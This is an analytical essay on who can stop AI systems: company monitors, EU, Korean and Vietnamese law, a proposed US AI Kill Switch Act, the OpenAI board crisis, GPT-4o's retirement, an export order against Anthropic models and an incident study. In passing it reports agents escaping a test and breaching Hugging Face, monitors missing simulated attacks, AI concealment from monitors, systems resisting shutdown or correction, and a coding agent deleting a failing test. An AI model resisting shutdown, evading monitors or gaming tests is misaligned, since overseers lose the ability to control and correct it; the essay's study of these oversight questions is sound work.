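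The rule also has no effect until monitoring raises an alarm. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it was judging its own system with hindsight. Anthropic, a rival developer that says it has built a similar tool, published less favourable results after running 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these aren't everyday detection rates, but they do show that a strict deadline is of little use if the monitoring misses the problem.

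OpenAI can also stop agents that its customers are running. According to its *Misalignment monitoring* documentation, a monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt the conversation, though it can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A business that uses such an agent therefore has the right to override it but is also subject to OpenAI's right to do so.

Companies' published safety policies deal mostly with whether to develop or release a model. Perez found that none of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI commits the company to being able to stop a model already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closest, because it requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every user.

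### Regulators and ministers

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots. The Act calls this a "request", but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment that delayed the stop-button requirement also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

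The Commission's power covers a model's presence on the European market. It doesn't let the Commission press a deployer's stop button, and it might not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. OpenAI says the model behind the July breach was internal and had never gone on sale, so it is unclear whether the Act applied. National regulators can order the withdrawal or recall of a risky AI system, but the Act gives the company up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long in an emergency.

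South Korea has a more urgent power on paper. Under a 2020 law on information technology, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law only allows the science minister to recommend that companies build a shutdown function, and a company without one might reasonably claim good cause. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. The power therefore has legal force but lacks practical capacity. The 2020 law also names no lead agency, so in a crisis each agency head could wait for another to act.

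Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require its suspension. China's rules on generative AI, which mostly concern illegal content, let regulators suspend a service, but mainly when the provider has refused to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

The United States has no equivalent law. California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 require large developers to report critical incidents, but Perez notes that neither law lets the recipient of a report stop the model. When the federal government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

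### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a federal shutdown power. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply to a company that offers such a system to others and that, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial use. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year afterwards. Because the test uses the previous calendar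 year's revenue, the law might not cover a company with a very capable first product until the January after it started selling it.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, cut off a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In the hospital example, stopping the current version would do much less harm if an earlier one could still read most scans. CISA would not have to impose such a requirement, and it would also have to consider the danger that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

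The emergency power depends on a covered incident, and the bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

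None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that an incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then check that the company has done so.

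Perez objects that the secretary would have to wait for a completed incident when harm might be imminent. The loss-of-control category makes this less of a problem than it seems, because a system can pursue the wrong goal for days before it hurts anyone. The category may even be too broad, because a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Perez's other objection, that an order would have no expiry date and no conditions for restarting, is harder to answer.

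A company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. Making companies obey an order while they contest it is sensible in an emergency, but a company that won its case after several weeks might already have lost many of its customers.

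Ordinary violations would carry civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be about 15 times its daily income. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same penalty would be only 15 percent of daily income. For the largest developers, the more serious threat is probably a court order, which the Attorney General could seek under another clause.

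The bill requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown but does not require them to test it. CISA would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one. CISA could perhaps require drills in its rules, but the only shutdown standards the bill tells it to publish are voluntary.

#### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. If Congress doesn't act by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so as a member of the House leadership, because Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

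The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Support for having this power is weak evidence of how voters would react if the government switched off a system they used every day.

#### Objections

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch would be a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with guaranteed government access, in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch only makes a service unavailable. The bill also leaves the switch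 with the company, and a company that runs its model on servers it controls can already turn it off. A forged order is a more realistic danger. Perez argues that any law of this kind should require companies to verify who is giving the order, which the bill doesn't mention.

The article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can shut it down. They have reason to worry, but Washington showed in June that it could cut them off without this law. A statute with stated triggers and court review might alarm them less than an unpublished directive.

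Critics have a stronger case about coverage. Revenue and computing costs measure a company's size better than they measure danger, and CISA would have a lot of discretion over both definitions. The supporters' best reply is that the thresholds are easy to check and spare small firms, and that CISA must consider a system's capabilities when it revises them.

The exemption for testing is the bill's most obvious flaw, since the breach that prompted it began in a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that one of the models involved had not been released, and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. Lawyers could argue that the exemption no longer applied once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI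 would presumably argue that the evaluation was still running. Some exemption is necessary, or companies would have to report every successful test, but it could exclude tests that affect outsiders.

Another opponent dismisses the danger as science fiction in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday* (2026). A week after introducing the bill, Lieu answered on television that advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents too. Lieu's answer is a good reply to doubts about the danger, but those incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are further evidence that the exemption is too wide.

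### What the existing rules leave out

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. This count slightly understates how often laws include such requirements. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one and leaving out international agreements, standards and company policies gives seven of sixteen. However, one of the seven is a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content, which requires a developer to cancel the licence of a customer who disables the labels. Only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws provide for stopping a system while it is running.

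Even those laws treat the system as if it were in one place. Perez lists six points at which someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. If the model's owner stops the model from answering, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and stopping the program won't cancel an order it has already placed. No law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply.

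The right to act and the ability to act can also end up with different companies. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system generally becomes its legal provider and takes on the duty to correct or disable it. The company that trained the model may still run it. That company must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but mainly so the provider can check that the system meets the Act's requirements before sale.

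| Holder | What the holder can stop | Who decides whether the trigger is met | Review | Regular testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deployer (from December 2027) | Its own use of a high-risk system | The deployer | The national regulator is told | Not required |
| OpenAI | Activity by its own models | OpenAI's staff and monitors | Internal | Up to OpenAI |
| European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | The Commission | EU courts | Not required |
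| Korean agency heads | Operation of an AI system or service | The agency head | None specified, but the recipient may show good cause | Not required |
| US homeland security secretary (proposed) | A covered AI system | The secretary | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | Not required |

None of the seven sets of binding provisions that Perez reproduces calls for regular tests of whether an AI system can be stopped. The AI Act requires suppliers to document their oversight measures before a system goes on sale, but AI systems change quickly, so a single check before sale could soon be out of date.

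### Restraining a company and restraining a model

The threat of fines under the AI Act and penalties under the Kill Switch Act gives companies reasons to build controls and to withdraw a dangerous product before a regulator steps in. In the threat model, the company is the governed party, L is the income and reputation it would lose, and p is its estimate of the regulator's resolve. The Commission's power over general-purpose models could therefore be effective for years without being used.

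Fines do not deter an AI model, and a stop button that nobody presses does not make it behave better. The button's value therefore depends entirely on whether it works when someone needs it.

Using shutdown as a threat, by training a model to behave well in order to keep running, would probably backfire, because a model with a reason to avoid shutdown could look for other ways to avoid it. Some AI systems have already resisted attempts to stop or correct them, mostly in tests. Researchers have therefore tried to design systems that are indifferent to being stopped.

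The law can still influence a model's behaviour through the company that trains it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company whose model interfered with a shutdown instruction could be ordered to withdraw the model. This gives companies a strong reason to train models that don't interfere, but also a reason not to look too closely for incidents. The company would usually be the first to know about an incident and would decide whether it met the definition. The bill penalises failure to report, but CISA would have to discover the incident to impose the penalty.

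The regulator's threat is therefore only as credible as its sources of information. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a dangerous general-purpose model, but it can't itself demand access to the model.

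## What happened when overrides over AI were used

Since 2023, OpenAI's board, OpenAI's managers and the US government have each used override rights over AI. The board fired the company's chief executive but gave up that decision in under five days. The managers withdrew a popular chatbot and restored it about a day later. The US government kept two of the most capable commercial models offline for more than two weeks and obtained new commitments from the company that made them.

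### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's six-member board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and investors had no say, although Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion. The founders wanted people without a financial stake to be able to step in if the business conflicted with the mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. The right was closer to a reserve power than to a stop button, because it let the board override the person running the company. The board had never removed a chief executive in almost eight years.

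On Friday 17 November, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said on a podcast that they had kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Kerr had reasoned the same way about Whitlam. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had considered the move for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends.

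OpenAI's directors had not planned for what followed their vote to remove Sam Altman. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive, but she sided with Altman, and they replaced her within two days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who was also a director, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to his return, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

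The board's legal right to remove Altman was never in serious doubt. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board failed because nearly everyone who knew how to run the business was ready to leave with him. Hart's power plant would fail for the same reason if it bought the coal mine and replaced the manager. By contrast, when Kerr dismissed Whitlam, he had Fraser waiting in another room to take over, and public servants kept working.

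Disuse explains little of this. A board that had dismissed several chief executives before would have faced the same letter, though experience might have taught it to find a willing successor first and give better reasons.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At the time, though, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who held this override would have been using it on a board they sat on.

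The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even when the company's own rules would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this power is dormant. If the committee tried to use it against the staff's wishes, employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

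### A chatbot that users wanted back

A developer can withdraw a model by no longer running it, and OpenAI has done this many times. In April 2025 it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT without much complaint. That month it also withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of finding that the update made the chatbot flatter people too much. This was easy because OpenAI could go back to the previous version.

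On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It did so for product reasons rather than safety, because it wanted one system that would choose the right model for each question. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and he soon added that the company would give plenty of notice before removing it again.

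Later that month a family sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their teenage son to kill himself, and other families later sued too. OpenAI denied responsibility. The families objected to the same warm, agreeable manner that other users wanted back. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model for safety reasons, it might well have faced the same protest, including from some of the people it was trying to protect.

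In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Some protested again, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

OpenAI's earlier retreat had thus not lastingly weakened its ability to retire the model. In the threat model, backing down once should make the next challenge more likely, and users did challenge the company again. But c, the downside of using the right, had since fallen, because most users had moved to newer models whose tone they could adjust and the rest had two weeks' warning. OpenAI had made GPT-4o easier to switch off by giving its users an alternative, whereas the hospital in the earlier example made its AI harder to switch off by cutting the staff who could replace it.

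### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both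 models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic could shut down a model within hours, but not for only some people. An order aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans' access to the models too, which made it much more disruptive than its text required.

#### An established tool with a new target

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Whether the letter was the first use of the power therefore depends on whether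 the power is defined by the procedure or by what it controls.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this risk as his reason for acting, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

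A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

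The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, selling access may come close to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The analogy is good, but distilling a model may now be easier than reconstructing a large program.

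Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that explained how to build a cyberweapon might be a controlled export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop those answers.

In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the technology or source code wasn't transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power. The opinions are worse for the government than simple disuse, because BIS had said in writing that its power didn't reach this far. After the tariff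 ruling in February, a judge might well have been suspicious of such a new use of an existing law.

No judge ruled on the order while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the legal question undecided.

#### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

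David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon. Rozenshtein relates Sacks's account that export controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

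Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after more than two weeks of testing, reported that the model had written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do the same.

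Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models it had tested, so other people could check. The government published no comparable evidence. More than 100 cybersecurity experts said in an open letter that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). Many signatories do this work for a living and wanted the models back, so they were not neutral either. Still, Anthropic's account of what the technique could do is better supported than Sacks's.

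The officials may still have been reasonable to act on 12 June. They had a demonstration from a credible company, and the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. But they had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so they were in a better position than most to ask for details before giving Anthropic 90 minutes.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that letters of this kind don't require such a review.

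In June, four House members from both parties had questioned that point in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They noted that the 2018 law requires consultation between departments and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler's answer may be correct for the military intelligence rule, but it leaves doubt about the order's other legal ground. The members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and who would decide, neither of which the order specified.

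#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were weighing the harm on both sides, because its users were few, already vetted and best able to use it for defence.

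The public had to wait for a technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often than before. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. The government obtained these commitments without a new law or a court ruling. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) concludes that companies in Anthropic's position may do better to cooperate than to sue. That is probably good advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the government can keep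 using a power that a court might strike down.

#### What other developers learned

In the threat model, one successful override makes everyone else expect another. An early sign of this came on 26 June, when OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. It released the model widely in July. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for a review of up to 30 days. The review is officially voluntary, but HSF Kramer doubts that companies can treat it that way after what happened to Anthropic.

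Kessler encouraged that view. When a House committee member asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Charteris had told Kerr much the same about the Crown's powers, but he thought they worked without being used, whereas here the government had to use its power once before companies took it seriously.

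OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway. Perez notes that the company had had voluntary testing agreements with the government since 2024, and that it complied under protest. The timing suggests that the June order helped, but one company's decision two weeks later is weak evidence of lasting deterrence.

The deterrent could also disappear quickly if a court held that BIS has no authority over access to models, because developers would then know that BIS could not enforce its next letter. The government has already lost a related case. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. In August, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Washington Examiner, 2026).

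Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) argues that the episode made reliance on American models look like a strategic weakness to foreign governments, though few countries could build equivalents. If some of them find other suppliers, a future American order will affect fewer people abroad.

The next order could be less disruptive at home. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can tell foreigners from Americans, the government will be able to cut off foreigners without annoying American voters and businesses. That lowers c and makes the power easier to use. Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who had questioned the June order, took a different approach and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

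### What a larger sample shows

Three well-known episodes are little evidence of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez's broader study covers 1,213 incidents, and in about 80 percent of them nothing stopped the system. The study's method needs some explanation.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit has compiled from public reports. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 to develop coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then applied the rules to the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental and settled most disagreements between the models by a procedure written before the full results were in.

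Perez counts an override as a stop only if it interrupted harm in progress. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The 80 percent figure therefore measures how often harm was interrupted, and it understates how often someone eventually withdrew the system.

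Companies and other private institutions made 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. Most stops were therefore decisions made by people. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because of its racist posts.

In another 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. With the 241 stops, that makes about 580 incidents in which a working override was available, and people used it in only about 41 percent. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how often holders of override rights over AI act when they have grounds to. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because the database misses many successful stops. Perez also didn't record when each holder had last used the override, so the data can't show whether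 disuse made them slower to act.

In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and a technical means in 126, though technical gaps were more common for physical harms and for systems that act with little supervision. Legal gaps outnumber technical ones overall partly because harms from fabricated images and other AI-generated content are classified as legal gaps by rule. Excluding all informational harms, which include much of this content, leaves 270 legal gaps and 76 technical ones, almost the same ratio. This doesn't completely remove the rule's effect, because some deepfakes are classified as economic or societal harms.

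In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. That figure overstates their reliability, because most incidents had no stop and even two careless coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible only 60 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. The split between 340 unused stops and 632 missing ones depends on that judgement, so it is much less certain than the number of stops.

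The database also contains little evidence about the kind of AI agent that worries safety researchers most. Of the 30 systems that acted with little supervision and lacked a technical means of stopping them, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Perez found just two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The breach of Hugging Face happened too late to be included.

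### Did disuse matter?

None of the rights in the three episodes had been dormant for long. OpenAI retired models routinely, BIS sent letters regularly, and OpenAI's board had existed for less than eight years. The episodes are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to use a power for the first time, or against a new target, than of whether powers weaken over decades of disuse.

The outcomes depended much more on what the affected people could do in return than on whether the override had been practiced. OpenAI struggled to remove GPT-4o despite having practice, while the government had little trouble applying export controls to something they had never covered. OpenAI's employees could leave within days and its subscribers could cancel. Ontario's education workers had similar leverage in 2022 because they could close the province's schools. Anthropic could only sue or negotiate, and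 it could not remove the commerce secretary.

The threat model fits the June order fairly well, because other developers had a reason to revise their estimate of p and OpenAI cooperated soon afterwards. It fits the removal of Altman less well. The directors never threatened to use their power, so we can't tell from his earlier conduct whether a credible warning would have changed it. They also feared how he would react to a warning, and his reaction to the dismissal suggests they were right to.

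There is almost no sign that leaving override powers unused created a rule against using them. OpenAI's employees objected to the board's decision and the lack of reasons given, but did not argue that the board had lost its power by never using it. The closest thing to such a rule was the old advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that remote access is not an export. The Commerce Department acted against that advice and got most of what it wanted, but avoided having a judge decide whether it had the authority to do so.

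A lack of practical capacity explains more. OpenAI's board had no one who could keep the company running without Altman, and Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users. Nobody had ever built these capacities, so they could not have decayed. A drill might have exposed either problem beforehand without harming anyone. The board could have asked who would run OpenAI on the Monday after a dismissal, and BIS could have asked Anthropic how it would exclude foreign users.

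The episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem about shutting down an AI system that people depend on. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year when OpenAI withdrew it, and some of its users were deeply attached to it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government acted. Customers could go back to the models they had used the week before, and few could have built anything important around the new one. If the government had waited three years, its legal power might have been the same, but hospitals and banks would have been among those asking it to reconsider.

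## How institutions keep a rarely used power credible

Institutions have several ways to keep a power usable when they hope never to need it, but most protect only one kind of force, such as practical or legal. A drill tests whether a stop button works, but not whether a court would uphold the order to press it. A written list of grounds for using the power helps in court but doesn't keep anyone's skills fresh.

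### Drills

American presidents can interrupt every radio and television station in the country to address the public in a national emergency, but none has ever done so. The government has kept such a system since the early Cold War, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency didn't run the first nationwide test until November 2011. Although stations had tested their own equipment for years, the national alert failed to reach nearly a fifth of them, and others broadcast garbled sound or none. After repairs, a second test in 2016 reached roughly 95 percent of stations. The law now requires a national test at least every three years.

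One agency sends the test alert, but stations report the results to another, the Federal Communications Commission, which publishes a summary. This makes it hard for the agency responsible for the system to hide a bad result. An AI company that chose the date of its own shutdown drill and kept the results to itself would have a strong incentive to test on a quiet night and to test only the switch.

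Drills also carry risks. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. A shutdown drill should therefore include switching the system back on, and staff need a reliable way to tell a test from a real order. Perez wants companies to verify who is giving a stop order using equipment that the AI agent can't reach, so that the agent can't decide for itself whether the order is valid.

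Perez would also require every company in a position to halt an agent to maintain the means to do so, under a joint plan agreed before the agent goes into use. Perez warns against relying on goodwill, drawing on the response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus firms and internet registries worked together to contain the worm, but one participant recalled that nobody could force a member to do anything, because the member would quit.

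### Smaller steps

An institution whose only option is drastic will let many violations pass, because most do less harm than the override would. The European Union had this problem with its power to suspend a member state's voting rights, which it has never used. Every other government must first agree that the state has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. In 2012 José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, called the power the "nuclear option" and asked for something milder.

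In 2020 the EU gave itself the power to withhold money from a member state with the approval of only a large majority of governments. Two years later the Commission proposed freezing €7.5 billion meant for Hungary. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority and made other changes, and the governments reduced the freeze to €6.3 billion but still imposed it. The new power had led to some reforms within two years, when the EU's more drastic power to suspend a member's voting rights had gone unused for more than two decades.

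A milder sanction strengthens a threat when it fills gaps in enforcement, but it can weaken the threat when it replaces the full override. Suppose that crossing a line gains the governed party 4 and a full override imposes a loss of 10. If the holder uses the override on 45 percent of crossings, the expected loss is 4.5 and the governed party holds back. If the holder also uses a milder sanction, with a loss of 3, on 45 percent of the remaining crossings, the expected loss rises to about 5.2. But if the holder uses the milder sanction on 80 percent of crossings and the override on only 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 3.4, and crossing becomes worthwhile.

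OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026, as Perez recounts. Its safety policy says it will halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company said it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It moved Astra into isolated test environments and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, but kept developing the model. This was a reasonable response to an uncertain result. It also meant that the company had still not halted development under the policy, and outsiders could not tell how certain it would need to be before it did.

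The Kill Switch Act would give a regulator similar choices, from slowing a system to shutting it down. Perez adds that an order should name the activity to be stopped and affect other users as little as possible.

### Written criteria

Writing down the grounds for using a power protects its legal force and makes its use easier to defend in public. In 1936 H. V. Evatt, the Australian judge whose book on the reserve powers Kerr knew well, argued for turning these powers into definite rules. If Australia had done so, Kerr and Whitlam could not have disagreed in 1975 about whether the dismissal power existed, and Whitlam would have known the grounds for using it.

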